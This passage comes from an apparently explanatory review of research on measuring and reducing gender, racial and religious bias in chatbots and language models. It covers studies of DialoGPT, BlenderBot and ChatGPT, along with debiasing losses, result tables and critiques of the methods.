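where g is the correct gender and the sum covers both genders. L₁ is small when the gender part points to the right answer, so the chatbot has a reason to use words like "actress". L₂ is smallest when the rest of the reply leaves the odds at 50–50. (Liu and colleagues print L₂ with the opposite sign, which would reward a confident guess, but their description leaves no doubt about the aim.)

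The autoencoder learned only from filtered examples, so it should not treat "jealous" as a normal sign of gender, and the word should end up in the rest. If the chatbot keeps calling women jealous, the discriminator learns to predict "woman" from that word, and L₂ rises. Training alternates between two steps for the discriminator and two for the chatbot, followed by one step of ordinary training on messages without gendered words to preserve the chatbot's ability to answer them.

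### Equal treatment and worse replies

Liu and colleagues compared the methods on the same Twitter data and on 500,000 exchanges from a film forum on Reddit. They used 30,000 pairs of test messages for each dataset. In this table, diversity is the number of different two-word sequences divided by the total number of words generated.

| Training | Offensive, Twitter (men / women) | Offensive, Reddit (men / women) | Diversity, Twitter | Diversity, Reddit |
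|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.5% / 22.3% | 21.3% / 27.3% | 2.90% | 0.51% |
| CDA | 30.8% / 32.1% | 38.3% / 52.9% | 1.28% | 0.30% |
| Embedding regulariser | 24.1% / 24.1% | 48.1% / 48.1% | 1.91% | 0.83% |
| Adversarial | 12.8% / 13.3% | 17.4% / 17.8% | 3.46% | 0.92% |

On Reddit, the embedding regulariser produced perfect equality between the two groups, but the chatbot was offensive almost half the time. It counts as fair by the definition above, unlike the original chatbot, which was offensive about women far less often. Any measure based only on the gap between two groups has this flaw. On Twitter, the regulariser also cut diversity by about a third.

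The adversarial chatbot did best in every column. Its replies also shared slightly more words with the human replies. BLEU-1, which measures this overlap, rose from 7.4 to 7.7 on Twitter and from 11.9 to 12.8 on Reddit. The regulariser lowered BLEU-1 to 6.9 on Twitter and left it almost unchanged on Reddit.

These results probably overstate how well the adversarial method works. Liu and colleagues stopped training when the chatbot passed a fairness test on a validation set, which they built the same way as the test set. They also used a tenth as many message pairs as in *Does Gender Matter?*. The remaining gap in offensive replies on Twitter, about half a percentage point, was not significant with 30,000 pairs (p = 0.083), but the same gap would have been clearly significant with 300,000.

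The chatbot also came to treat men and women more equally by dropping certain subjects. On Twitter, the original used 13.6 career words per 1,000 replies about men and 1.9 per 1,000 about women. After adversarial training, these rates fell to 0.6 and 0.4. Family words fell from 31.7 for men and 149.9 for women to 3.5 and 3.8. The retrained chatbot rarely linked work with men because it rarely mentioned work at all, which isn't what most people would want from debiasing.

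The penalty does not apply to anything the autoencoder classifies as a gender feature. The adversarial chatbot replied that a sick boy was a very handsome man, and said twice in one reply that a sick girl was a beautiful woman. Liu and colleagues present this as a success because they count "handsome" and "beautiful" as acceptable gender features. A chatbot could apparently comment on women's looks more often than men's without being penalized. The autoencoder also leaves some gender information in the "rest". A simple classifier could still guess the gender from it with 68% accuracy on Twitter and 60% on Reddit, so the penalty on L₂ will sometimes fall on harmless words.

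Chance may account for some of the differences between methods. The untreated generative chatbot was offensive in 37% to 40% of its replies in one study and 17% to 22% in the other, although both teams used the same type of network and the same Twitter exchanges. Different test messages may explain part of this gap. But if the untreated chatbot's rate can differ by 18 points between studies, a single training run per method is weak evidence for ranking the methods.

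### Religion, race and queerness on Reddit

In *RedditBias*, Barikeri, Lauscher and colleagues (2021) extended the evidence beyond gender by studying the smallest version of DialoGPT, a chatbot with 117 million weights built on a pretrained language model. Microsoft made DialoGPT by further training GPT-2 on 147 million Reddit exchanges, after removing offensive phrases with a large blocklist.

The researchers first listed words for a minority group, a dominant group, and the stereotypes about the minority. They then searched Reddit for comments that combined a minority with a stereotype, such as "Muslims are" with "dangerous". Annotators judged 11,873 comments, both as a whole and by the few words around the group's name. The two judgements could differ, since a comment that mocks a prejudice may contain a prejudiced phrase. The annotators identified 6,872 biased phrases about Jews, Muslims,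 black people, women, and LGBTQ people.

The test compares perplexities. For a sentence x of N tokens, perplexity is

PP(x) = exp(−(1/N) · Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁))

Barikeri and colleagues computed the perplexity of each biased phrase and of a copy naming the dominant group instead, for example "that Muslim is dangerous" and "that Christian is dangerous". After removing pairs with extreme values, they used a t-test to compare the averages. A negative t means the stereotyped phrases have lower perplexity on average, so DialoGPT assigns them a higher probability than the copies.

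DialoGPT was significantly biased against Jews and Muslims compared with Christians. The result for gender was in the stereotyped direction and those for race and queerness were in the opposite direction, but none of the three was significant. Barikeri and colleagues suspect that the blocklist had removed much of the racist and homophobic language, which is often openly offensive, but had missed religious stereotypes that can be expressed without rude words, such as Jews playing the violin.

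The DialoGPT gender test used about 250 phrases, against 300,000 message pairs in *Does Gender Matter?*, so it can only detect much larger effects. It does not show that DialoGPT had no gender bias while the Twitter chatbots did. Perplexity also depends on how common a word is. The word list pairs "bisexuals" with "monosexuals" and "afroamericans" with "angloamericans", and a sentence with "monosexuals" will have high perplexity under almost any model, whatever it says about them. Comparing the same names in neutral sentences would have accounted for this.

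### Three losses for DialoGPT

Barikeri and colleagues adapted three debiasing objectives from earlier work. In each case, the total loss is λ_LM · L_LM + λ_D · L_D, where L_LM is the ordinary language-modelling loss and L_D is the debiasing penalty.

The language model debiasing loss (LMD) applies wherever a group's name occurs in the training text. It penalises any difference between the probabilities that the model gives to the two paired names, t₁ and t₂, at that position:

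L_LMD = (1/|P_t|) · Σ |log(p(t₁) / p(t₂))|

P_t is the set of pairs that contain the name in question. The loss is zero if "Muslim" and "Christian" are equally likely there.

Attribute distance debiasing (ADD) applies where a stereotype word such as "dangerous" occurs. It compares the model's vector for that word in context, a, with the output vectors of the two names, and penalises any difference in similarity:

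L_ADD = Σ |cos(t₁, a) − cos(t₂, a)|

The hard debiasing loss (HD) starts from the differences between the paired names' output vectors, (t₁ − t₂)/2. A matrix decomposition finds the k main directions among these differences, b₁ to b_k, enough to cover at least half of their variance. The loss then penalises any part of the stereotype word's vector that lies along them:

L_HD = Σ |b_j ⟨a, b_j⟩|

If "dangerous" is at right angles to the direction from "Christian" to "Muslim", it points to neither.

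None of the three formulas directly penalises a high probability for "dangerous" after "that Muslim is", although most phrases in the dataset put the group's name before the stereotype. DialoGPT predicts text from left to right, so it uses the vector at "dangerous" to predict the next word. ADD and HD therefore directly even out which group's name follows the stereotype, and LMD evens out which name appears at its own position. Training may still change the probability of "dangerous", because all predictions share the same weights, but minimising the loss doesn't require this. The perplexity test doesn't isolate that probability either, because it also includes the probability of the name.

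Barikeri and colleagues tested whether reducing bias made the model worse at two dialogue tasks. One was dialogue state tracking, in which the model identifies what the user has asked for so far, such as a cheap hotel in the north of a city. The other was writing replies.

| Method | Bias against Jews no longer significant | Bias against Muslims no longer significant | Lowest state-tracking score (original: 0.944) |
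|---|---|---|---|
| LMD | No | Yes | 0.687, after debiasing for race |
| ADD | Yes | No | 0.688, after debiasing for gender |
| HD | Yes | Yes | 0.881, after debiasing for Muslims |
| CDA | Yes | Yes | 0.946, after debiasing for queerness |

Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) performs best, but here it means training DialoGPT on "that Christian is dangerous" as well as "that Muslim is dangerous", which makes the chatbot fairer by teaching it to insult both groups.

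Where DialoGPT had no significant bias to begin with, all four methods tended to bias it in the opposite direction from the stereotype. It came to link "criminal" with "caucasian", "nurse" with "father" and "sinful" with "heterosexual", in a few cases significantly. This may be because the training sets were tiny, with 720 to 1,521 phrases for each kind of bias, and because the settings that Barikeri and colleagues tried gave the penalty on differences at least 1,000 times the weight of the language-modelling loss. They conclude that developers should measure bias both before and after debiasing.

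The two scores near 0.69 look like failed training runs rather than a consistent effect of debiasing, because a model that answered "yes" to nearly every question would score about the same. When the models wrote replies, BLEU-4, which counts four-word sequences shared with human replies, stayed close to the original 1.58. LMD made DialoGPT much worse at predicting ordinary Reddit comments, but this did not show up in its replies. However, Barikeri and colleagues trained each debiased model again on each task before scoring it, so the scores show that a debiased model can still learn to converse, but not whether it stays debiased while it learns.

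### A reply that is biased only after certain questions

The measures so far mostly judge a reply, or a sentence, by itself. But the reply "Most of them, yes" is harmless if the question was whether nurses work at night, and biased if the question was whether women are bad at maths. VADER would score it the same in both cases, and it contains no career or family words.

*Towards Identifying Social Bias in Dialog Systems* (Zhou, Deng and colleagues, 2022) introduces CDial-Bias, a Chinese dataset built around this problem. It contains 28,343 question-and-reply pairs from the website Zhihu about race, gender, region and occupation. Annotators decided whether a reader needs the question to interpret the reply, whether the reply expresses a bias or discusses one, which group it concerns, and whether its attitude is biased, neutral or opposed to bias. They needed the question to interpret 10,972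 replies, or 39%. A reply counted as biased if at least one annotator labeled it that way, and 7,233 replies met this standard.

Zhou and colleagues then trained classifiers to predict the attitude. With both the question and the reply as input, the classifier scored 67.8 out of 100 on self-contained replies and 55.6 on replies that depend on the question, such as "Most of them, yes". When they removed the questions, the second score fell only to 53.3, so the classifier evidently made little use of the question when it was available. Baidu's commercial filter for toxic text scored 13.9 at finding biased replies, against 59.9 for the best classifier trained on the dataset.

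They used that classifier to compare four Chinese models, which each answered each of 262 questions from the dataset ten times. They also labelled 100 replies from each model by hand. All four models gave biased replies. EVA2.0 did so most often, followed by CPM, a general language model prompted to chat. EVA and CDial-GPT gave fewer biased replies, but partly because they avoided the subject. For example, CDial-GPT answered 13 of 100 questions with "I don't know."

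The most useful comparison is between EVA and EVA2.0, because they have the same structure. EVA2.0's developers had cleaned its training conversations so that replies were more relevant, fluent and entertaining. EVA2.0 rarely dodged a question, and it was more biased than EVA. A low bias score can therefore be a by-product of dull replies, as with the embedding regulariser on Twitter, and making a chatbot more helpful can expose bias it had already learned. The questions were all about sensitive subjects, though, so the results don't show how often the models are biased in ordinary conversation. Lan, Su and colleagues (2025), in *McBE*, tested Chinese-capable models newer than these four on 4,077 items in 12 categories of bias and found some bias in all the models.

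### The same ideas on newer models

Nobody appears to have published a 2025 or 2026 test of these particular losses on a current conversational model. One reason, according to *DeCAP* (2025), is that debiasing by fine-tuning has mostly suited small models such as BERT and GPT-2, and researchers have turned to prompts for larger ones. The general approach is still in use, however. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes Wang and Demberg's method, which combines several debiasing losses for large language models. *LFTF* (2025) reports that a targeted form of fine-tuning greatly reduced gender bias in Llama 3 8B and the chatbot Vicuna 7B without lowering their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

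Close relatives of two of the DialoGPT losses have had a broader test. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, applied four methods to ten models with 1 to 7 billion weights, three of them tuned for chat or instructions. Two of the methods resemble HD. They find a bias direction v from pairs such as "He is" and "She is", and remove it from the model's internal vectors h while the model runs:

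h_debiased = h − α · proj_v(h)

Setting α = 1 removes the whole component along v. A third method, BiasEdit, resembles LMD. It changes some of the model's weights so that a stereotyped sentence and its opposite become equally likely, and it uses a second loss to protect the model's language ability. The fourth method is prompting the model to give unbiased answers.

Removing the direction at one layer lowered the StereoSet stereotype score in 35% of runs, and removing it at five layers did so in 42.5%. A random change would lower the score about half the time, so these results are no evidence that projection works. BiasEdit lowered the score in 72.5% of runs, but it was trained on StereoSet examples, apparently including most of those in the test. These figures also count any fall in the score as a success, even if the score drops below 50, which indicates the opposite bias, as happened with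 DialoGPT.

Chand and colleagues also measured biases that the methods did not target. On a score that combines bias with language ability, the methods significantly improved the targeted bias in 20.6% of cases and significantly worsened another bias in 31.5% of the comparisons. For example, reducing racial bias could worsen the model's score for bias about professions. One explanation is that a model doesn't store gender, race and religion separately, so changing one disturbs the others. The paper also cites Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg's earlier finding that projection can hide a bias without removing it, because words that shared a stereotype remain clustered.

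StereoSet compares the probabilities of given sentences, not the replies that users read. *BiasFreeBench* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2025) scored the replies of seven chat and reasoning models. One of its tests uses questions that can't be answered from the information given, such as whether the jogger or the wheelchair user is the productive one. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Method | Replies counted as free of bias |
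|---|---|
| Untreated | 52.4% |
| Fine-tuning on replies that contradict stereotypes | 52.1% |
| Training to prefer such replies over stereotyped ones (DPO) | 58.6% |
| Subtracting the weight changes that make a model biased (task vector) | 82.8% |
| Prompt to reason step by step and avoid bias | 82.8% |

The task vector lowered the model's accuracy by 23 points on a reading test and 34 points on a test of cause and effect, while the other training methods in the table hardly changed either score. The scoring again doesn't penalize overcorrection, because a reply that picks the wheelchair user counts as free of bias, although the question gives no grounds for that answer either.

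Xu and colleagues found that prompts generally worked better than training, and that this advantage grew with model size. But *Bias after Prompting* (2025) reports that none of the prompts tested on Llama 3 8B consistently kept the model's existing biases out of its answers across different groups.

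## How chatbots respond to a user's name

The tests on Twitter and Reddit chatbots mostly changed whom a message was about. A chatbot can also respond differently depending on who is writing, and a user's first name is often the first information it receives about them. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) recounts that economists have long sent employers identical résumés under different names, and that the résumés with white-sounding names got more calls back. The same method works on chatbots because a name should make no difference to most requests.

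### Two copies of BlenderBot

In *Hi, my name is Martha*, Smith and Williams (2021) tested BlenderBot, a text-only relative of Multi-Modal BlenderBot that learned from the same kinds of text. They had two copies of the chatbot talk to each other for twelve turns. Each copy received a random persona, and the first speaker always opened with "Hi! My name is" and a name from a list. Because the personas were random, any consistent difference between conversations that began with women's names and those that began with men's must come from the names.

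To study gender, Smith and Williams used an existing list of 383 names. To study gender and race together, they combined several lists into a set of 732 names. One list came from US mortgage applications, in which people state their own race or ethnicity. From it, they took the 200 most common names for which more applicants belonged to a given group than to any other, so a name can count as Hispanic even if most people who have it are not. They then sorted these names by gender using Social Security records since 1920.

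Smith and Williams compared averages for whole groups of names, because names don't form natural pairs like "king" and "queen". Danielle, for example, could as easily be matched with Russel as with Josh. In about a million conversations, "mom", "mall" and "fashion" were among the words most overused after women's names, and "finance", "poker" and "engineering" were among those most overused after men's.

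To get a single figure, they gave each line to a classifier that guesses the gender of the speaker or of the person addressed. If the lines carried no information about the gender of the first speaker's name, the classifier would be right half the time, so the bias score is

bias = share of correct guesses − 50%

For the replies to the named speaker, the score was 1.54 percentage points, meaning the classifier was right about 51.5% of the time. The effect is small, but most small talk has nothing to do with gender, and a better classifier might have found a larger one. The average score over both speakers also rose the more exclusively a name belonged to one gender. It was 0.15 points for names with fewer than 75% of their bearers, counted at birth, of the associated gender, and 1.53 points for names with more than 99%. A few unusual names are therefore unlikely to explain the result.

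The results for race are less reliable. "Interesting name" appeared almost entirely in replies to Asian American or Pacific Islander names (64% of uses) and Black names (35%), and Black names drew 57% of the uses of "pretty name". Black names also accounted for 96% of the uses of "real name", but over 90% of these uses were replies to "Prince", whom BlenderBot took for the musician. The 96% figure is therefore weak evidence that BlenderBot insultingly questioned whether Black names were real. Similarly, "that name" is linked to white names only because BlenderBot often answered "Martha" with "WHY DID YOU SAY THAT NAME", much like a line in the film *Batman v Superman*.

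### Model size

Smith and Williams conclude that larger models are more biased. They compared three sizes of BlenderBot and a DialoGPT model they fine-tuned on ConvAI2. The last column shows the correlation, across occupations, between how often an occupation comes up after women's names and the share of Americans in that job who are women.

| Model | Weights | Bias, named speaker's lines | Bias, partner's lines | Correlation with real occupations |
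|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 3B | 2.7 billion | 1.22 | 1.54 | 0.58 |
| BlenderBot 400M | 400 million | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| DialoGPT | 345 million | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| BlenderBot 90M | 90 million | 0.20 | 0.88 | 0.02 |

The largest model is clearly the most biased, but the others don't follow a trend. The partner's lines matter most here because they correspond to a chatbot answering a user. On these lines, the smallest BlenderBot is eight times as biased as the middle one. The occupation figures also exaggerate the effect of size. When a small model never mentioned an occupation, Smith and Williams recorded it as 50% women, which pulls the correlation towards zero.

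Smith and Williams made the middle model by distillation, training a small model to match the word probabilities and internal vectors of a larger one, BlenderBot 3B. The small model still ended up with far less bias. One explanation is that a small model makes less use of details from earlier in the conversation, including the name. If so, the larger model's bias is a side effect of using what users tell it, and better chatbots would probably have more of this bias unless developers work to reduce it.

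### Three ways to weaken the link

All three remedies start from conversations that BlenderBot 3B had with itself. Name scrambling replaces the first speaker's name with a random one and trains the chatbot on the altered conversations. The first speaker in a conversation about shopping may change from Danielle to Josh, for example, so the name no longer helps to predict the topic. This is a form of CDA that needs no list of word pairs.

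Controlled generation uses control tokens, as on LIGHT, but with two new ways of choosing the labels. In one version, the gender classifier labels each line male or female if its confidence exceeds 55%, and neutral otherwise. The other version counts words. For each token, it computes

R = frequency in conversations with names of one gender / frequency in all conversations

and labels a line as biased if the average R of its tokens is above 1.008. In use, the chatbot always receives the label for neutral or unbiased text.

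Unlikelihood training changes the loss. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, invented it to stop language models from repeating themselves. In one of their tests, 43% of the word sequences in a model's text were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. Ordinary training raises the probability of the correct next token, x_t, given the text before it, x_<t. Unlikelihood training also penalises the probability of each token c in a set C of unwanted ones:

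L = −log p(x_t | x_<t) − α · Σ log(1 − p(c | x_<t))

The sum runs over C, and α sets the weight of the penalty. An unwanted token with a probability of 0.01 adds 0.01 to the sum, one with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with a probability of 0.9 adds 2.3. Welleck and colleagues penalized tokens that had already occurred in the text. Smith and Williams instead penalized the tokens that BlenderBot overuses after names of the first speaker's gender, in proportion to the overuse. If "mall" is such a token for women's names, it is penalized after "Danielle" but not after "Josh".

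This version applies the penalty only at points in the training conversations. Once a chatbot has written a few words of its own, it may face a context that never occurred in training. The sequence-level version therefore has the chatbot complete a reply itself, starting from a random point in a conversation, and penalizes the overused tokens it writes.

The table shows the bias in the partner's lines, first after a name and then after an introduction such as "Hi! I am a petite woman". No remedy used such introductions in training. The vocabulary gap combines the differences in word use between conversations with women's names and those with men's names.

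| Training | Bias after a name | Bias after "I am a…" | Vocabulary gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.54 | 2.56 | 0.098 |
| Own conversations, unchanged | 1.28 | 2.31 | 0.103 |
| Name scrambling | 0.13 | 2.08 | 0.035 |
| Control tokens from the classifier | 0.86 | 2.57 | 0.215 |
| Control tokens from word counts | −0.20 | 1.73 | 0.150 |
| Unlikelihood, token level | 1.22 | 1.74 | 0.108 |
| Unlikelihood, sequence level | 0.26 | 0.93 | 0.074 |

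The second row is the right baseline because all the retrained models used the single most probable token at each step, whereas the original used beam search, and because training on its own conversations already lowers the score a little. Compared with this baseline, name scrambling removes about 90% of the bias after a name but only 10% of the bias after "I am a petite woman". The chatbot has learned to ignore names, but most of its bias about women remains. Ignoring names may be enough for an assistant that schedules meetings, the use Smith and Williams suggest.

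Sequence-level unlikelihood generalised best to the new introductions, probably because it penalises the stereotyped words directly. The token-level version hardly changed the bias after a name, but after the new introductions it did about as well as the control tokens based on word counts. The control tokens improved some classifier scores but widened the difference in vocabulary, which a developer checking only the classifier would have missed.

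Crowdworkers compared the better version of each remedy with the original model, at least 400 times per question. They preferred the word-count model's named speaker for a long conversation 56% of the time, but judged the sequence-level unlikelihood model's named speaker more human only 44% of the time. Both results were statistically significant. Name scrambling made no significant difference to either judgement.

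Scrambling also helped with race, although the training used a list sorted only by gender. The vocabulary gap across all eight combinations of gender and race fell from 0.145 in the original to 0.043. Training on unchanged conversations raised it to 0.254, which suggests that training a chatbot on its own output can widen the gap.

### The same request to ChatGPT

The two copies of BlenderBot, a research system, made small talk, but people ask ChatGPT for help with job applications or for something to watch. ChatGPT can also use a name the user has given. In 2024, OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* examined whether ChatGPT's replies to the same request change when only the user's name is different. OpenAI calls this first-person fairness because it concerns the person using the chatbot. Research on hiring or credit scoring instead examines how an institution's system treats the people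 it makes decisions about.

The study drew on millions of real requests. Staff could not read so many private conversations, so the study used a language model, GPT-4o, to compare the replies and judge whether their differences reflected a harmful stereotype. In one example, a user asked for simple projects for "ECE". The chatbot suggested projects in early childhood education when the user had a woman's name, and in electrical and computer engineering when the user had a man's name.

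OpenAI found harmful stereotypes in around 0.1% of cases overall, and in up to about 1% in some areas for older models. Open-ended tasks with long replies had the highest rates, and "write a story" had the highest of all. Answer quality did not differ between groups. These rates can't be compared with BlenderBot's 1.5 points, because Smith and Williams counted any difference that revealed a gender, while OpenAI counted only differences that its grader rated as harmful.

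Human raters agreed with the grader more than 90% of the time on gender, and less often on race and ethnicity. Even 90% agreement may not be enough, because harmful stereotypes are so rare. Suppose that one pair of replies in 1,000 contains a harmful stereotype and the grader wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would then flag about 50 harmless pairs for each harmful one. If the score subtracts cases in which the stereotype runs the other way, random false alarms should roughly cancel out, since they should be about equally common in both directions. But if the grader fails to recognise some racial stereotypes, the measured rate will still be too low, so the figures for race deserve less trust than those for gender.

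### Before and after reinforcement learning

OpenAI also compared its models before and after reinforcement learning. In this training stage, the model writes replies, a reward model or another source of feedback scores them, and high-scoring replies become more likely. Reinforcement learning substantially reduced the harmful stereotypes that the grader found.

Comparing a chatbot before and after reinforcement learning is more informative than ranking finished chatbots, because both versions share the same pretraining and can receive the same requests under the same names. A stereotype that appears before reinforcement learning must have come from an earlier stage, and a fall in the rate afterwards is an effect of the later training. Bias from earlier stages therefore did reach the replies at first, but later training removed much of it before the model was released. On LIGHT, the last stage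 of training added bias because the conversations were unbalanced. A pretrained model's bias is therefore a poor predictor of the finished chatbot's bias unless the later training is also known.

Before reinforcement learning, a model's stereotypes may come partly from example conversations and not only from web text, because developers usually fine-tune the model on such conversations first. Experiments that vary the pretraining itself can separate the two sources. A lower rate of stereotyped replies after reinforcement learning also does not show that the model has lost the association. The model may have learned when not to express it, which would be good for most users, but an unusual prompt might still elicit the stereotype.

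The grader, GPT-4o, is a further complication because it is an OpenAI model that went through similar training. If reinforcement learning teaches models to avoid the stereotypes that this grader recognises, the measured improvement will be larger than the real one. The comparison with human raters eases this concern, at least for gender.

### A harder test for newer models

OpenAI still tested GPT-5.5 for first-person fairness in April 2026. In the version that OpenAI used for GPT-5.6 that summer, a user begins with "Hi, I'm" and a name such as Brian or Ashley, and the chatbot greets the user by name. The user then makes a request such as "Write a fairytale." GPT-4o still grades the differences. The test has more than 600 requests, which OpenAI chose because they produced high rates of bias in the older GPT-4o-mini.

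OpenAI describes these requests as ten times harder than ordinary use and divides the result by ten to estimate how often the difference would occur in practice. It would report a 2% gap on the test as 0.2%. This correction is doubtful for models other than GPT-4o-mini. Another model may be most biased on requests that GPT-4o-mini handled well, which the test leaves out. Newer models will also tend to look better than GPT-4o-mini on requests picked for its failures, even if they are equally biased overall. The test is more useful for detecting when a new model is worse than the last one than for estimating how much bias users will encounter.

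### What else a name reveals

Parents choose names according to fashion, income, religion and country of origin, so a difference between replies to Martha and to Latonya may have several causes. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) tried to separate some of these causes. They asked six models that run on a user's own computer to fill the blank in a sentence with one of two first names, and balanced the pairs so that they could study age and gender separately. Across 300,000 answers, the models preferred names that were older, more popular, whiter and less stereotypically male. Gender had the strongest effect, followed by age, popularity and race.

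An audit that compares old-fashioned white names with recent Black ones could report an age effect as racial bias. However, choosing a name for a sentence is a different task from replying to someone with that name, and the effects may not rank in the same order.

The way a name is split into tokens can also affect how a chatbot responds to it. Language models split rare words into several tokens, and *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026), a study of search systems, notes that the names in its test that split this way are mostly Asian, Black and Hispanic. A system that handles such names badly will treat these groups worse even if it has learned no stereotype about them. In that case, scrambling names in the training conversations might help less than including more rare names.

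Not every difference is harmful. OpenAI found that stories for users with women's names had female protagonists more often, which some users may like. Smith and Williams aimed for a chatbot that makes no assumptions from names, but they acknowledge that some people might feel this erases their identity. They suggest that, ideally, users could choose. A bias score that counts every difference will penalise stories with heroines, but limiting it to harmful differences requires someone to judge what is harmful.

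### Audits with other cues

A chatbot can learn a user's gender or race from a name, an outright statement, dialect or earlier conversations. An audit that uses names measures how a chatbot treats women only if audits that use other cues give similar results. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) tested this with 14.8 million prompts. Different cues for the same group changed the replies in only moderately similar ways. The measured gap between groups varied in size and even in direction, so a chatbot can appear to favour one group when the cue is a name and the other when the cue is something else.

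*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) compared six cues and found strong correlations between them in the average reply for a group. Most of a reply depends on the request, whatever the cue, so these averages can agree closely even when the small differences between groups, which an audit of bias measures, do not. The more explicit cues also produced stronger bias than the implicit ones. This suggests that a test with names may understate the bias that appears when users state their gender or race directly, although few people begin a request that way.

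Evidence that names affect a model's output is weakest when the model makes decisions about people other than the user. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* describes a study in which Vohra and Ravikiran gave models applications in hiring, lending and medical triage that differed only by name. None of the 36 preregistered comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Without that correction, about two would be expected to pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. Asking a model to rank the applicants instead of rating them affected the results about as much as the applicants' group did.

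Even without a name, a chatbot could treat users differently based on how they write. The same review cites findings that models make racist decisions from dialect alone, and that nine open-weight models could detect demographic identity from the prose of résumés without names. A chatbot trained by name scrambling could still pick up such cues from the rest of the message.

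## What fine-tuning changes in a biased language model

OpenAI compared its models before and after reinforcement learning, but both versions shared one pretrained model, so the comparison doesn't show how much the replies would differ with a different pretrained model. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) varied both the pretrained model and the later training by swapping two language models' instruction data, the example requests and answers that teach a pretrained model to behave as an assistant.

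### Exchanging the instruction data

To test whether a model's biases come from pretraining or from instruction data, Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-7B and T5-11B on both models' instruction datasets, which are public. OLMo's dataset, Tulu-2, consists of conversations between users and an assistant. T5's dataset, Flan, contains more than 1,000 language tasks, each written as a single instruction and its answer. If instruction data cause the biases, the two models trained on Flan should have similar biases, whereas if pretraining causes them, the two versions of OLMo should have similar biases.

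Chance also affects the outcome, because a random seed determines the order of the training examples and the starting values of some weights. Itzhak and colleagues therefore trained each combination with three different seeds, which gave twelve models. The seed sometimes made a large difference. On a scale from −1 to 1, the three T5 models trained on Flan scored −0.04, −0.08 and 0.67 for in-group bias (the tendency to favour one's own group), so researchers who trained only the third would have reported a strong bias.

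The experiment mainly measures cognitive biases, errors of reasoning that psychologists first described in people. In a test of anchoring, for example, the model plays a manager who must decide what share of some resources to allocate. The model answers two versions of the question, one of which first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74%. The score is the difference between the two answers, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. Itzhak and colleagues tested 32 biases this way, 30 of them with 1,000 cases each.

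They then treated each model's 32 scores as the coordinates of a point, so that models with similar biases lie close together. Models with the same pretraining were 1.18 apart on average, and models with different pretraining were 1.33 apart. For instruction data, the averages were 1.24 for the same data and 1.28 for different data, not much better than random groups. An algorithm that sorted the models into two groups by their scores on individual scenarios separated the OLMo models from the T5 models with two exceptions. Pretraining therefore mattered more than instruction data, but a 12% difference in average distance is modest, and models within each group still differed a great deal.

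The table shows three of the 32 biases, averaged over seeds.

| Pretrained model and instruction data | Belief bias, valid arguments | In-group bias | Stereotyping |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, Tulu-2 | −0.20 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| OLMo, Flan | −0.23 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| T5, Tulu-2 | 0.08 | 0.49 | −0.01 |
| T5, Flan | 0.10 | 0.19 | −0.06 |

Belief bias means judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of by its logic. Before fine-tuning, OLMo scored 0.04 and T5 scored −0.03, so neither had much belief bias. Fine-tuning moved OLMo's score below zero and T5's above zero, whichever dataset Itzhak and colleagues used. This difference evidently came from the pretrained models, but an audit of them before fine-tuning would have missed it.

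Only the last two columns report results on social bias. The stereotyping test measures whether the model's judgement changes when the question mentions a person's group. The average change was close to zero in all four combinations, so there was almost no effect to attribute to either the pretrained model or the dataset. In-group bias was larger, but neither source predicts it consistently, and it varied a lot between seeds. The finding that bias comes mainly from pretraining therefore applies to cognitive biases, and extending it to gender or race would require further evidence.

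OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, and either difference could explain part of the split. Itzhak and colleagues checked their result on six models that other teams had fine-tuned from Llama2-7B or Mistral-7B on either Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B are much more alike than OLMo and T5, and the six models again grouped by pretrained model more than by instruction data. However, one team had fine-tuned all three Mistral models and none of the Llama ones, so its training settings may have contributed to the split.

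### Two sources, either of them sufficient

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about social bias. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model that fills in missing words, for two tasks. One classifier predicted a person's occupation from an online biography with the pronouns removed. It correctly identified surgeons 1.3 times as often when the original biography used "he" as when it used "she". The other detected toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages and was biased against comments that mentioned certain groups. Some of the largest biases were against comments containing the word "gay".

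Steed and colleagues altered the bias of the pretrained model before fine-tuning it to classify occupations from biographies. They subtracted a gender direction from its vectors, added random noise to its word embeddings, or replaced all its weights with random ones, which amounts to having no pretraining. The bias of the fine-tuned classifier hardly changed. With the strongest debiasing, its biases across 28 occupations correlated at 0.96 with those of the untreated version. Without any pretraining, the correlation was still 0.93, although accuracy fell from 86% to 80%. A model with random weights starts with no stereotypes, so the biographies alone must have been enough to produce the bias.

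In the untreated model, upstream and downstream bias did correlate across occupations, at 0.43. Steed and colleagues used a regression to find out why:

log(TPR_she / TPR_he) = β₀ + β₁ · upstream bias + β₂ · share of "she" biographies + controls

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of people in an occupation whom the classifier correctly identifies. The upstream bias is RoBERTa's tendency to predict "she" over "he" in sentences such as "she is a nurse". Raising the share of "she" biographies in an occupation by 10% was associated with a 6.5% rise in the TPR ratio. Lowering the upstream bias by as much as the debiasing did for nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5%. Most of the correlation therefore seems to arise because the pretraining text and the biographies contain the same stereotypes.

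Balancing the biographies, with as many women as men in each occupation, had almost no effect on the pretrained model, whose biases before and after correlated at 0.94. Equal numbers don't change how the biographies describe women and men, and the classifier could still learn from those descriptions.

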